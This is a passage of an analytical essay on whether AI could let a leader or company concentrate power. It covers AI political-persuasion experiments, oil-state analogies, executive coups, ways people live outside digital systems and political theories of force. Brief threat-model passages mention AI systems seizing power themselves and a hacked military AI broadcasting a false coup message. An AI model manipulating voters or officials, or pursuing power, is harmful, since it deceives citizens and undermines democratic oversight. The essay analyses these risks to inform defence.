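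This is probably the most plausible route for a chief executive, who does not command any police. But biased advice works only while the people receiving it trust it and have no better adviser. Ordinary wealth has the same limits. Silvio Berlusconi owned Italy's largest private television company and was prime minister three times, for about nine years in all. He still left office each time through ordinary politics, because owning the channels did not give him control of parliament or the voters.

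In the essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, lists four tools that could help someone seize or entrench power: fully autonomous weapons, AI surveillance, AI propaganda and AI advice on strategy. Amodei agrees that the need for human enforcers limits today's autocracies. But he thinks surveillance and propaganda alone might be enough to take over a country, without any clear moment when outsiders would realise what was happening.

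Amodei doubts that control requires a physical presence, since people already do a lot on behalf of others they have never met. He was writing about AI systems that seize power for themselves, but the point applies at least as well to a president, whom most soldiers never meet. Soldiers know that a president, unlike such an AI, has a right to give them orders.

Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest threat, followed by democracies with advanced AI, and puts AI companies last of four because they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz finds that ranking curious and expects the advantage to go to whoever has the most cooperative AI and access to capital. Amodei's ranking seems better supported for seizing power, at least while human police have to decide whose orders to follow.

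### When a government no longer needs taxpayers

Elected governments have a financial incentive to look after their citizens, because healthy, educated people earn more and pay more tax. Hadshar worries that governments would lose this incentive if AI companies provided most of their income. Elections might continue, but governments would mainly serve those companies.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after allowing for differences such as income. He suggested that oil money lets governments keep taxes low and spend generously, so people demand less say in government, and that it also pays for security forces.

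Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that oil-rich countries may have been undemocratic for reasons that predated oil. They followed individual countries over time, in some cases back to 1800, and found that growing dependence on oil or minerals did not generally make a country less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil began to harm democracy only around 1980. Before the nationalisations of the 1970s, foreign companies had kept much of the profit, leaving governments less to spend on staying in power.

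If Andersen and Ross are right, the effect of AI wealth will depend on who gets it. A government that taxed AI companies heavily or owned them might come to resemble an oil state. If the companies kept the profits, the government would still need its taxpayers, but the companies would have more money to spend on influencing it.

There is also much stronger evidence that oil helps dictators survive than that it destroys established democracies. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969, and has remained one. A rich democracy that grew dependent on AI revenue would probably start with similar advantages.

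*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, extends the argument. Oil revenue replaces taxes, but AI could also replace the people who pay them. Once AI does most jobs better and more cheaply than people, governments and companies have little financial reason to invest in people's education or health. Drago and Laine want to prevent this by spreading AI's benefits widely and strengthening democratic institutions before workers lose their bargaining power.

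Amodei makes the related point that democracy depends on the economy needing the whole population. He hopes that companies will choose to act in the public interest and that governments will redistribute wealth. Mowshowitz replies that no distribution of wealth would restore the leverage people had as workers. A monthly payment from the state may keep people comfortable, but it gives them nothing to withhold in a strike.

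Governments are still far from being able to fund themselves from AI companies, though. The American federal government collects about $5 trillion a year, more than 80% of it from taxes on individuals' incomes and wages. All of OpenAI's annualised revenue, about $50 billion, would cover roughly 1% of that $5 trillion if the government confiscated it.

The strongest form of this economic argument also depends on robots. If AI replaced accountants and programmers but not nurses, electricians and lorry drivers, a government would lose many taxpayers but still be unable to ignore a general strike. A five-year delay in robots would let those workers keep most of their leverage during that time, but a leader could win an election and dismantle the courts in less than five years.

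### How persuasive AI is

Persuasion would matter sooner. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, and rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after. After about nine minutes of conversation, they were on average 9.4 points closer to the position the model argued for than people who had no persuasive conversation. For the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, the estimated effect was 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start.

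The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Models told to use facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models simply told to be as persuasive as possible. These instructions also made some of the most persuasive models less accurate. In one version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 62% of claims were accurate with these instructions and 78% with others. In the most persuasive combinations, nearly 30% of the claims were inaccurate. But the falsehoods don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. A model told to make things up was no more convincing, and David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* (2025) that lies are not more compelling than truth.

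About 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. That is a lot for one short conversation, though an election campaign gives the other side plenty of time to answer.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also found some evidence that persuasion would be hard to monopolize. They estimated that ten times as much computing power would make a model only about 1.6 points more persuasive. Extra training raised a small model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, making it as persuasive as a much larger GPT-4o model from 2024. Opposition parties could afford such a model. But a better training method produced larger gains than computing power did, and a company could keep such a method secret.

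People may hold their views on a candidate more firmly than their views on an obscure policy. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI could change views on candidates during real campaigns in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in Nature. Their American experiment had more than 2,000 participants. Talking for about six minutes with a model that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, according to Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*. Experiments in Canada and Poland found larger shifts, of about 10 points among opposition voters. These effects were much larger than those usually found for political advertisements, and about a third of the shift lasted more than a month. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, quoted by Nature Asia (2025), noted that the models spread inaccuracies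 unevenly even when instructed to be truthful.

Changing someone's opinion may not change what they do, but AI models have also persuaded people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (April 2026) reported two experiments with 14,779 British adults. The models tried to get people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. Signing required entering a name and email address on a separate website. Persuasion raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a conversation about a neutral topic.

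Different approaches worked best for changing opinions and for getting signatures. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their minds, but it came last of eight strategies for getting them to sign. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. This suggests that AI could be better at mobilising a leader's supporters than at getting opponents to act against their own side.

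Participants in all these experiments were paid for their attention, and those in the *Nature* study also knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Campaigns find attention much harder to get. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on American campaigns in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), and their best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero.

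### What a few points can achieve

In 2024, Donald Trump won Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin by a combined margin of about 230,000 votes. Kamala Harris would have become president if about 115,000 of his roughly 8 million voters there had switched to her, in the right proportions across the three states. Suppose a chatbot conversation switched 2% of the Trump voters who had one. This figure is an assumption, because a 3.9-point shift on a preference scale does not mean that 3.9% of people change their vote. Harris would then have needed nearly 6 million conversations with Trump voters just before polling day. If the conversations had taken place a month earlier and only a third of the switches had lasted, she would have needed about 17 million, more than twice the number of Trump voters in those states. A campaign that reached 5% of those voters just before polling day would have switched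 about 8,000 of them.

An AI company is in a much better position to persuade people than a campaign is, because millions already consult its chatbot every day. Amodei thinks a model that got to know people over months or years could essentially brainwash many of them. The experiments so far provide little support for this. Giving models personal information about the people they were talking to added less than one point. But the participants had only short conversations, which are very different from years of advice from a trusted assistant. A company that tried to tilt the advice would also have to hide it from journalists and rivals, who could test the chatbot by asking it the same questions.

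Small shifts in votes have the most effect where electoral rules magnify them. In Hungary in 2010, Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party and its ally won 53% of the vote and 68% of the seats, which let them write a new constitution without the opposition. In 2014 they won 45% of the vote and 133 of 199 seats, the minimum they needed for the two-thirds majority to change the constitution again. They could have lost that majority if the vote had shifted against them by a point or two.

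A leader may also need to persuade only a few people. Removing an American president takes 67 of the Senate's 100 votes, so 34 loyal senators can prevent it. 80,000 Hours imagines an AI system studying each member of Congress and offering them money and superhuman help with re-election. Nobody seems to have tested how well this would work on politicians, who are used to people trying to influence them.

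Changing officers' political opinions by a few points would do little for a coup, because officers mainly want to know which side their colleagues will join. AI could mislead them about this. In another scenario from Forethought, most of a country's military personnel use the same AI system for strategic advice. A few senior officers hack it and use it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Other officers then see no point in resisting. They need to believe this single lie only until the plotters have secured the main government buildings. Officers who could telephone colleagues or watch the president on television might discover the truth in time.

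### When soldiers and officials have to choose

One objection is that courts, civil servants and soldiers still have to cooperate. An officer might obey a president's order to arrest a burglar but refuse an order to close parliament. Some executive coups have succeeded because these groups cooperated, and others have failed because they refused.

| Leader | Attempt | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
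| Alberto Fujimori, Peru, 1992 | Dissolved Congress and suspended the constitution | The army supported him and surrounded Congress | Stayed in power until 2000 |
| Jorge Serrano, Guatemala, 1993 | Dissolved Congress and dismissed senior judges | The Constitutional Court ruled against him and the army withdrew its support | Lost office after a week |
| Kais Saied, Tunisia, 2021 | Suspended parliament and dismissed the prime minister | The army blocked the gates of parliament | Won another term in 2024 |
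| Pedro Castillo, Peru, 2022 | Announced that he was dissolving Congress | The army and police refused to support him | Removed and arrested the same day |
| Yoon Suk Yeol, South Korea, 2024 | Declared martial law and sent troops to parliament | The troops did not stop lawmakers from voting against him | Gave up after about six hours |

Two Peruvian presidents, 30 years apart, tried to dissolve Congress and rule by decree. Fujimori had the military commanders' support before he announced the move. Castillo apparently had no such support, and his own police escort detained him as he tried to reach the Mexican embassy.

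Guatemala's judges had no troops, but their ruling made it clear to officers and officials that Serrano's orders were illegal, which gave them a reason to abandon him. AI could help a leader produce a convincing legal argument that such orders are lawful, but the argument would be less convincing if the country's highest court had already rejected it.

Yoon's failure is the best evidence here that robots matter. Commanders later testified that he had ordered them to drag lawmakers out of the chamber. They did not, and 190 lawmakers voted unanimously to end martial law. South Korea's Constitutional Court credited the outcome to citizens who resisted and soldiers who carried out their orders half-heartedly. Robots that obeyed the president might have emptied the chamber before the vote.

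Fujimori and Saied were also popular when they acted, while Castillo and Yoon were not. If popularity affects whom soldiers obey, persuasive AI could help even a leader who needs the army. But five cases are too few to establish that it does, and leaders often become popular because of events that messages can't easily change. Peruvians in 1992, for example, had lived through hyperinflation and years of guerrilla war.

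A leader can also gain power through elections and appointments, without giving soldiers an order they are likely to refuse. In February 2020, El Salvador's president, Nayib Bukele, entered the legislature with armed soldiers to demand approval for a security loan. He left without it and was widely condemned. He achieved far more through the legislature after his party won 56 of its 84 seats a year later. On its first day, the new legislature dismissed the attorney general and all five judges of the constitutional chamber. The replacement judges decided that Bukele could run for a second consecutive term, which the constitution had seemed to forbid, and he won it in 2024 with about 85% of the vote.

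Voters often fail to stop this kind of takeover. In *Democracy in America?* (2020), Matthew Graham and Svolik asked Americans to choose between hypothetical candidates and found that only a small fraction would abandon their own party's candidate over an undemocratic position. But voters sometimes remove such governments. Poland's ruling party lost its majority in 2023, after eight years in which it weakened the courts and turned state television into its mouthpiece. During that time, a state-owned oil company also bought a large chain of regional newspapers.

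Replacing civil servants with AI needs no robots, and it would make it easier for a leader to gradually dismantle the checks on their power. But the leader would first need to get the dismissals past the unions, the courts and the legislature.

A five-year delay in robots would therefore matter little to someone in Bukele's position but could matter a great deal to someone in Yoon's. Bukele still relies on soldiers and police who could one day refuse his orders. But a leader who had already replaced the judges and won over the legislature could buy robots trained to obey the president, and few officials would be willing to object. In that case the robots would arrive after the takeover, and a delay would mainly give human soldiers more time to reverse it.

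## How far people can live outside controlled systems

Lockouts, blackouts and AI surveillance all work through systems such as bank accounts, digital identities, phone networks and cameras. Offline evasion means living, trading and organising outside them. If a courier is paid in cash, carries no phone and eats at her sister's house, a ruler has little to switch off, so someone has to go and find her. If enough people could live like this, remote coercion would replace few human enforcers, and the argument that AI-enabled power concentration must wait for robots would be stronger.

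Economic evasion means trading in cash, by barter or on informal credit, such as a shopkeeper's tab. Communicative evasion means sending messages by courier, through apps that pass them directly from phone to phone, or over smuggled satellite terminals. Institutional evasion means running separate schools and clinics, and collecting taxes to pay for them. Cameras are harder to avoid because they also record people who have no phone or account. Hong Kong's protesters tried to defeat the cameras with umbrellas, masks and laser pointers, according to Anastasopoulos and Lian.

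### Why a substitute weakens a threat

Remote coercion deters people only as much as losing the service would hurt them. Someone with a good substitute loses little and has little reason to obey. To control that person, the ruler has to use physical force or destroy the substitute, which usually means sending people, for example to raid markets or search roofs for satellite dishes.

The inequality for blackouts and lockouts shows how much a substitute matters. If it makes up for a share s of the loss, the threat keeps someone at home only if:

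(q − r) × (1 − s) × L > c

In the earlier lockout example, protesting cost an extra $890 on average. If cash and friends make up for 80% of the loss, the average cost falls to $178.

The argument is sound, but it matters only if substitutes are good enough, last long enough and let people do something the ruler wants to stop.

### Markets, cash and donations

North Koreans have relied on markets since state rationing broke down in the famine of the 1990s. In a survey of people who had left the country, 72.2% said they had never received food rations, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Over Half of North Korean Residents Dissatisfied with Power Succession*. The government later began to license and tax many markets, and 414 were official in 2022, according to 38 North's *Beyond State Control* (2025).

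Since 2020 the government has been taking back control of this trade. Ishimaru (2026), a journalist with contacts in four North Korean cities, reports that the government banned market traders from selling grain around January 2023. Traders now have to register their goods with barcodes and get most of their stock from state shops, which set the prices. Customers increasingly pay with QR codes, but power cuts often force them to use cash.

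Much of this crackdown depends on people. Plainclothes inspectors make undercover purchases and search bags and phones. Traders respond by moving into back alleys or delivering by bicycle, but 38 North notes that the cost of hiding raises their prices and drives customers away. Daily NK reports that illegal markets for day labour have survived repeated crackdowns. Markets have fed much of the country for about 30 years, but there is no sign of them supporting an organised opposition.

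Many people elsewhere also work outside official systems. The International Labour Organization estimated that 58% of the world's workers, about two billion people, were in informal employment in 2022. World Bank researchers estimated informal output at about a third of GDP in emerging and developing economies. Cash use varies widely even among rich countries. In 2024, people used cash for 52% of shop payments in the euro area, according to the European Central Bank, but only 14% of consumer payments in the United States, according to the Federal Reserve. The World Bank found that about 1.3 billion adults had no financial account that year.

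These figures overstate how many people could escape a lockout, because informal workers often use the same systems as everyone else. A street vendor in Nairobi or Mumbai may pay no income tax but take most payments by phone.

Informal credit can replace banks for a while. *Money in an Economy Without Banks* (1978), by the economist Antoin Murphy, describes how people in Ireland kept paying one another by cheque when a strike closed the main banks for more than six months in 1970. Pubs and shops accepted cheques from customers they knew, though no bank would clear them during the strike. But people expected the banks to honour the cheques after reopening, and they couldn't expect this for a cheque from someone the government had locked out of the banking system.

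Myanmar's resistance has raised money to oppose a hostile government for much longer. After the army seized power in February 2021, ousted politicians formed the National Unity Government (NUG), which supports armed groups across the country. The NUG had raised more than $100 million by January 2023, according to The Star's *Myanmar shadow government raises US$100mil to oppose junta* (2023). About 45% came from interest-free bonds that the NUG will repay only if it wins.

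*Financing the Anti-military Resistance* (Tuseng, Khual and colleagues, 2024) analysed a survey of 1,818 people in Myanmar and abroad, of whom 67.2% had donated. Many respondents feared that the central bank was watching their transactions. Some instead used hundi, an informal system in which a broker takes money in one place and a partner pays it out in another. It leaves little trace in the banks' records but costs more.

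The NUG also runs an online bank that uses cryptocurrency. By August 2026 the bank reported that it had moved more than $2.44 billion in three years, according to DVB, a Burmese broadcaster. That total counts every transfer, so it is far more than the resistance had to spend. The NUG told DVB that it had given its forces just over $30 million since they were formed. Its latest rounds of funding gave more than 360 units a total of about $1.3 million, or roughly $3,600 each.

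Donors who leave digital records are still at risk. In September 2026 the government said it had identified more than 2,700 people who gave to one NUG fundraising site. It had arrested 21 of them and planned to close accounts linked to the funding, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Myanmar arrests 21 over alleged donations to opposition-linked fundraising*. Many of the others may live abroad or in areas the army does not control. The government could close their accounts in Myanmar, but it would need soldiers or police to arrest them.

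### Dishes and mesh apps

During Iran's blackouts of 2026, Starlink terminals were the main way around the state's filters. Ahmad Ahmadian, an activist who helps Iranians get online, estimated in January that the country had about 50,000 smuggled terminals (Michigan Public, 2026). SpaceX, Starlink's owner, had apparently waived its fees in Iran. By March a terminal cost about $4,000, partly because the war had disrupted smuggling by sea (Al-Monitor, 2026), but a covert network was still bringing terminals into Iran that spring (The National, *Smuggling ring funnels Starlink into blacked-out Iran, report says*, 2026).

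Fifty thousand terminals is one for every 1,800 Iranians. If 20 people shared each one, about a million could get online, or just over 1% of the population. That is enough to send videos abroad but not to coordinate crowds in 200 cities.

Iranian police found Starlink terminals hard to eliminate. They seized 997 and detained 163 people in four months, according to TRT Haber's *İran polisi*, a Turkish report from August. At that rate, seizing all 50,000 would take almost 17 years. Iran still bans the terminals, though its own army reportedly used Starlink after American forces disrupted its other communications, according to Naharnet's *Iran calls seized Starlink devices 'spoils of war'* (30 November 2026).

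Mesh apps don't need a dish, because each phone passes messages by Bluetooth to nearby phones, which pass them on until they reach the recipient. When Nepal's government banned social media in September 2025, downloads of one such app, Bitchat, rose from 3,344 to 48,781 within days. Avetisyan took those figures from one of the app's developers (*Nepal’s Social Media Ban Triggers 48,781 Bitchat Downloads During Protests*). Iranians downloaded another mesh app, Noghteha, more than 72,000 times, according to Aceto and colleagues, though it is unclear how secure it was.

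Download counts are weak evidence of how many people used an app or whether it helped them. The Nepalese could still use the rest of the internet, and their government fell within days. Protesters in Hong Kong used an older app, Bridgefy, in 2019, but researchers have broken its security several times, according to *Distributed Intelligent Ad Hoc Routing Agents for Communication at Protests* (2026). A government that can read the messages might prefer to leave such an app running.

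Small radios that cost €30 to €80 each can send messages several kilometres without a phone network. But DW's *Could 'mesh networks' help overcome state internet blocks?* (2026) explains that a message can be no longer than a short text and that police with the right equipment can locate the sender. Enough people also have to own the radios before a crisis begins. It is unclear whether activists in authoritarian countries use them.

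### Kosovo's parallel state

Kosovo's Albanians went furthest in living outside state institutions. Serbia revoked the province's autonomy in 1989, and the authorities then dismissed large numbers of Albanians from their jobs and shut Albanian pupils and teachers out of school buildings. Over the next decade, the Albanian majority ran its own schools and a network of clinics, mostly in private homes.

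People paid for this through a tax that nobody could legally enforce. Local treasurers visited households to agree contributions, asking people with jobs for 5% of their income. Prishtina Insight's *How to build a parallel state* reports that the tax raised 111.5 million German marks (about €57 million) inside Kosovo between 1992 and 1998, and had 282,603 contributors in 1997. Most contributions came from households rather than individuals, so the tax may well have covered more than half of the Albanian population. Education received 91% of the 1997 budget.

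Couriers carried up to a million marks at a time in bags across the border from Albania. The organisers said they lost only 0.59% of their money in seven years, even though the police could confiscate it and jail the treasurers.

This was impressive, but a poor substitute for a state. In the early years, university students sat on the floor in houses without desks or blackboards and took notes on their laps, according to Prishtina Insight. The parallel parliament met once, and the prime minister worked from Germany. *Foundations of Kosovo's parallel state* (Pula, 2025) describes the republic they claimed to govern as largely a political fiction that helped to mobilise people.

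Pula also explains that Serbia tolerated political dissent, including public calls for independence, but would not tolerate an Albanian armed force. The parallel institutions kept Albanian education going for almost a decade, but Serbian rule ended only after a guerrilla war and a NATO bombing campaign, when Serbian forces left in June 1999.

### Help from beyond the ruler's reach

In all these cases, people depended on money, goods or technology from places their government did not control.

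| Case | How long it lasted | What it sustained | Outside help |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea's markets | About 30 years, now shrinking | Food and income for much of the population | Goods from China |
| Kosovo's parallel institutions | Most of the 1990s | Schools, clinics and teachers' pay | Donations from Albanians abroad, a bank in Albania |
| Myanmar's resistance finance | Since 2021 | Funding for more than 360 armed units | Donors abroad, cryptocurrency |
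| Satellite terminals in Iran | Through both blackouts of 2026 | Internet access for perhaps 1% of people | Smugglers and SpaceX |
| Mesh apps | Days or weeks at a time | Short messages between people near one another | Mostly foreign developers |

A satellite network is itself a controlled system. Iranians could use Starlink because SpaceX let them, and the company could disconnect them at any time. If the would-be ruler or an ally ran the satellite company, the terminals would be useless.

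### What evasion costs

People who live outside official systems usually earn less and reach fewer others. A designer who loses her accounts might repair clothes for cash, but she could no longer work for clients in another city. An organiser who gives up her phone can still recruit people she meets, perhaps five in an evening, but a post could have reached thousands. A ruler may be satisfied with this, because a movement that spreads by word of mouth grows slowly and gives informers more time to find it.

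City dwellers would find it hardest to leave these systems altogether. Humanitarian agencies plan for at least 15 litres of water per person a day. A city of a million people would need 15,000 tonnes a day, or 1,000 large tanker loads, which nobody could deliver in secret. Most city dwellers also buy nearly all their food.

A few people who are locked out can still live on what others share with them. If ten people each give up a tenth of their income, they can support one person who has lost everything. At that rate, a city could support at most about 9% of its residents, but it could easily support 1,000 organisers. The ruler could lock out the helpers too, but that would increase the number of people who need help and leave more people with nothing to lose.

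Trying to avoid surveillance can also attract attention. In *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch found that the police platform in Xinjiang flagged people as suspicious if they avoided their neighbours, rarely used the front door or used too much electricity. Where nearly everyone carries a phone, a man who leaves his at home every Thursday evening may stand out more than if he had taken it.

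Rulers can ignore many people who withdraw and still stay in power. In *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009), the anthropologist and political scientist James C. Scott argued that peoples in the hills of Southeast Asia avoided lowland states for centuries by living in places that were hard to reach and growing crops that were hard to tax. Kings still ruled the valleys. Scott thought that roads, railways and aircraft had made this kind of escape largely impossible since 1945. But a modern ruler who no longer needed people's taxes or labour might have even less reason than those kings to pursue people who left.

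### How much would be left to physical force

In a rich country where people rarely use cash, perhaps a few per cent of the population could live mostly outside controlled systems for a year. Where many people farm, trade in cash and live near an open border, it might be a quarter or more. These are guesses, since nobody seems to have measured it. Of these people, the ruler would have to find only those who also organised against the government.

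Suppose active opponents make up 0.5% of a country of 10 million, or 50,000 people. That is a cautious assumption, over 30 times the share that the Stasi counted in East Germany in 1989. Suppose too that a tenth of them could withstand a lockout in the rich country and half in the largely informal one. If finding each person takes an investigator six days, and arrests and prisons need as many staff as in the earlier force-size calculation, a one-month campaign would require:

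| | Rich country with little cash | Largely informal country |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents who could withstand a lockout | 5,000 | 25,000 |
| Investigators | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Arresting officers | 500 | 2,500 |
| Prison guards | 2,500 | 12,500 |
| Total | 4,000 | 20,000 |

Even with remote coercion, roughly 0.05% to 0.25% of the population would therefore still have to be controlled by physical force. Spreading the searches and arrests over a year would require far fewer investigators and officers, but would give opponents more time to recruit. Both totals are well below the 110,000 people the country would need to match Iran's Guards and Basij, but are still large enough for the cadre's loyalty to matter.

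Lockouts and blackouts would work best against activities that need scale or distance, such as large bank transfers, air travel and broadcasting to millions. They would do much less to stop face-to-face recruitment, small cash collections, smuggling or armed resistance. They would also do little against a crowd that had already formed, which could include far more than 0.25% of the population.

The estimate depends heavily on whether people can still use cash. In November 2016 India's government cancelled banknotes that made up 86% of its currency by value overnight, without sending anyone to collect them. People had to hand in their old notes at banks, but the government issued new ones, and within two years more cash was circulating than before. A ruler who never replaced the notes would make evasion much harder, though people might turn to foreign currency or barter, as many North Koreans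 have.

Satellites that connect directly to ordinary phones would help evaders, since there would be no dish to find. Neighbours could help them by sharing food or expose them by informing the police. The estimate would change most if one group controlled several countries, including those that evaders relied on for money, goods and satellite service. Kosovo's couriers could cross the border to a bank in Albania only because Serbia did not control Albania.

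## Is physical force the final basis of political power?

Even with lockouts and blackouts, a ruler might have to control several thousand people in a country of 10 million by physical force. They might matter more than their number suggests if accounts, permits and offices keep their hold on everyone else only because the ruler could use force in the end. Political theorists have argued about this for nearly five centuries. "Power rests on force" can mean any of these:

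- A ruler has to use or threaten force all the time, against nearly everyone.
- A ruler needs force in reserve, to deal with the few who disobey and to discourage the rest.
- When law, money and popularity favour different sides in a conflict, the side with more force wins.

A person can believe one of these without believing the others, and they have very different implications for robots.

### The case for force

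Thomas Hobbes published *Leviathan* in 1651, after a civil war in England. He argued that people are roughly equal because even the weakest can kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining with others, so nobody is safe. A neighbour's promise not to attack is worth little unless someone can punish the neighbour for breaking it. People therefore have good reason to accept a sovereign strong enough to frighten them all into keeping their promises. Hobbes wrote that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". The political theorist Hannah Arendt quoted this line in *On Violence* (1969) to explain why countries still go to war.

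But Hobbes also saw that a sovereign relies on other people to use force. In *Behemoth*, his history of the civil war, one speaker considers whether an army could make people obey the laws, then asks, "But what shall force the army?" Hobbes concluded that the powerful depend on what people believe, and he wanted the universities to teach obedience.

In *Politics as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber (1919) defined a state as a community that successfully claims a "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" within a territory. He argued that a state has to be defined by its means rather than its aims, because states have pursued almost every aim there is. Under his definition, others can use force legitimately only if the state allows it, as when a nightclub bouncer throws someone out.

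Weber said explicitly that force is neither the normal nor the only means a state uses. People usually obey because they accept the ruler's authority, whether from tradition, devotion to an exceptional leader or belief in the law, though fear and hope also play a part. Weber believed that a state needs force in reserve, but he thought the ruler's own staff, including the enforcers, were ultimately bound to the ruler by fear of losing their pay and social standing rather than by force.

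Weber also described how rulers came to own the tools of government. A feudal vassal brought his own equipment to war and paid for the administration of his district, so his lord had to rely on his loyalty. Officials in a modern state own neither the money they pay out nor the weapons they use. A soldier who deserts today usually has to leave the tank behind, but the ruler still needs a crew to operate it. A robot army would take this further, because the ruler would also own the robots that replaced the crew.

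Heinrich Popitz, a sociologist at the University of Freiburg, began his analysis of power with the human body. His main book on power appeared in English as *Phenomena of Power* (2017), and German sociology courses have used it since 1986, according to Harrington's review, *Heinrich Popitz, ‘Phenomena of Power’*. *Heinrich Popitz Düşüncesinde Şiddet ve Beden* (Aytekin 2024) explains that Popitz defined violence narrowly, as acts of power that deliberately injure someone physically. Anyone can commit such an act, because even a weak person who picks the right moment can injure a much stronger one, and nobody can make their own body invulnerable.

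Popitz thought killing was the limit of what one person can do to another, but he argued that even a ruler who can kill anyone has incomplete power, for two reasons. The ruler can be killed too, as assassins have often shown, and martyrs can refuse any order because they are willing to die. Robots could protect a ruler from assassins, especially treacherous bodyguards, but they would be less help against martyrs. For example, a robot can kill a prisoner who won't reveal a password, but that won't get the ruler the password from her.

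Popitz thought violence was only one form of power. Another was the power of people who design the buildings, machines and other objects that everyone else has to live with. For example, a payment system can reject one person's card without anyone touching her.

### The case for opinion

In *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, written in about 1548, Étienne de La Boétie asked why millions of people obey one man. He argued that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands of his own, so he relies on his subjects' eyes to spy on people and their hands to beat them. His subjects therefore don't have to attack him. If they stop serving him, La Boétie wrote, he will collapse like a statue that has lost its base.

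La Boétie thought people kept serving partly out of habit and partly because rulers distracted them. When the city of Sardis rebelled, the Persian king Cyrus opened brothels, taverns and public games there, which saved him the cost of a garrison. But La Boétie argued that tyranny depends mainly on a chain of people who profit from it. Five or six have direct access to the tyrant, 600 profit under them, and another 6,000 profit under those, in a chain that may extend to millions. He thought guards were mostly for show, and claimed that more Roman emperors were killed by their own archers than were saved by their guards.

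The chain makes La Boétie's advice harder to follow than he suggests. If only one farmer stops paying taxes, that farmer will lose the farm, because the tax collector still expects everyone else to obey. With the chain in place, the tyrant also doesn't need the consent of most subjects, as long as enough people in the chain cooperate. AI could make the chain much shorter. If software did the work of the 6,000, the five or six might need very few other people.

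Two centuries later, David Hume made the argument more precise in *Of the First Principles of Government*. The governed always outnumber their governors, so "Force is always on the side of the governed" and rulers have only opinion to support them. He applied this even to military despots. The sultan of Egypt might drive his unarmed subjects "like brute beasts", but he had to lead his Mamluk soldiers "like men, by their opinion".

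Hume used "opinion" to mean more than approval. It could be a belief that a government serves the general interest, has a right to rule, or protects rightful property. He accepted that people also obey from fear and self-interest, but thought opinion had to come first. Nobody would fear a tyrant whose only authority came from fear, because "as a single man, his bodily force can reach but a small way". People fear everyone else who obeys him. This is close to Singh's account of why soldiers obey a government they dislike.

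In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), Hume accepted that the very first governments must have rested on consent, since people are nearly equal in strength. But he thought that almost all governments in recorded history had begun with conquest or usurpation, and had usually ruled without their people's free consent. A conqueror can therefore rule for a long time, provided his own army believes it should obey him.

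The American political scientist Gene Sharp turned this tradition into a practical theory of resistance. In *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973), he listed what rulers need from other people, including labour, skills, money and belief in the ruler's authority. Rulers also need people to carry out punishments, so even rule by fear depends on cooperation. Sharp described 198 methods of withdrawing it, from boycotts to mutiny.

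Sharp also pointed out that physical compulsion can do little by itself. Police can carry a striking teacher out of the school or seize her savings, but they can't teach her class or physically force her to teach it. They have to get her to choose to teach, usually by frightening her. Robots couldn't physically force her to teach either, though a ruler with good enough AI might not need her.

Critics have found Sharp's theory too simple. Brian Martin objected in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power* (1989) that dividing society into rulers and subjects leaves out structures such as bureaucracy, which make it hard for individuals to withdraw their consent. Ralph Summy argued in the 1990s that resistance works only if the ruler depends on the people who are resisting, or on others who will act on their behalf. A ruler who wants a people's land and has no use for their labour loses little if they go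 on strike. AI could greatly increase the number of people whose labour rulers don't need. Soldiers who defect likewise have leverage only if the ruler needs them.

### Force as a reserve

In the 1960s, the American sociologist Talcott Parsons offered a way to combine the two sides by treating power as something like money. According to Scott (2020), Parsons saw power as one of four ways to get others to comply, along with money, influence and appeals to shared values. People accept a banknote because they expect others to accept it, and they follow an official's order for much the same reason. Parsons compared force to the gold that once backed a currency. People seldom asked for the gold, but they might if they stopped trusting the notes.

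No government has enough police to arrest everyone at once, just as no bank kept enough gold to pay all its depositors at once. Suppose a country's police can arrest 20,000 people at a time. If 2,000 people defy the government, all of them can expect to be arrested, and few others will join them. If 200,000 do so on the same day, each has only a one in ten chance of being arrested, which encourages more people to join, as in a bank run.

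François Chazel (1964), in *Réflexions sur la conception parsonienne du pouvoir et de l'influence*, argued against Parsons that power rests on control of force and exists before anyone recognises it as lawful. A conquering general has power over a city on the day he arrives, whatever its people think of him. But Hume could answer that the general arrived with thousands of soldiers who already believed they should obey him.

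Parsons's comparison also fits human police much less well than it would fit robots that always obeyed. Gold keeps its value during a bank run, but police officers may lose confidence in the government along with everyone else. If half of them stay at home on the day 200,000 people protest, the chance of arrest falls from one in ten to one in twenty. A ruler who relies on humans may therefore lose part of the reserve just when it is most needed.

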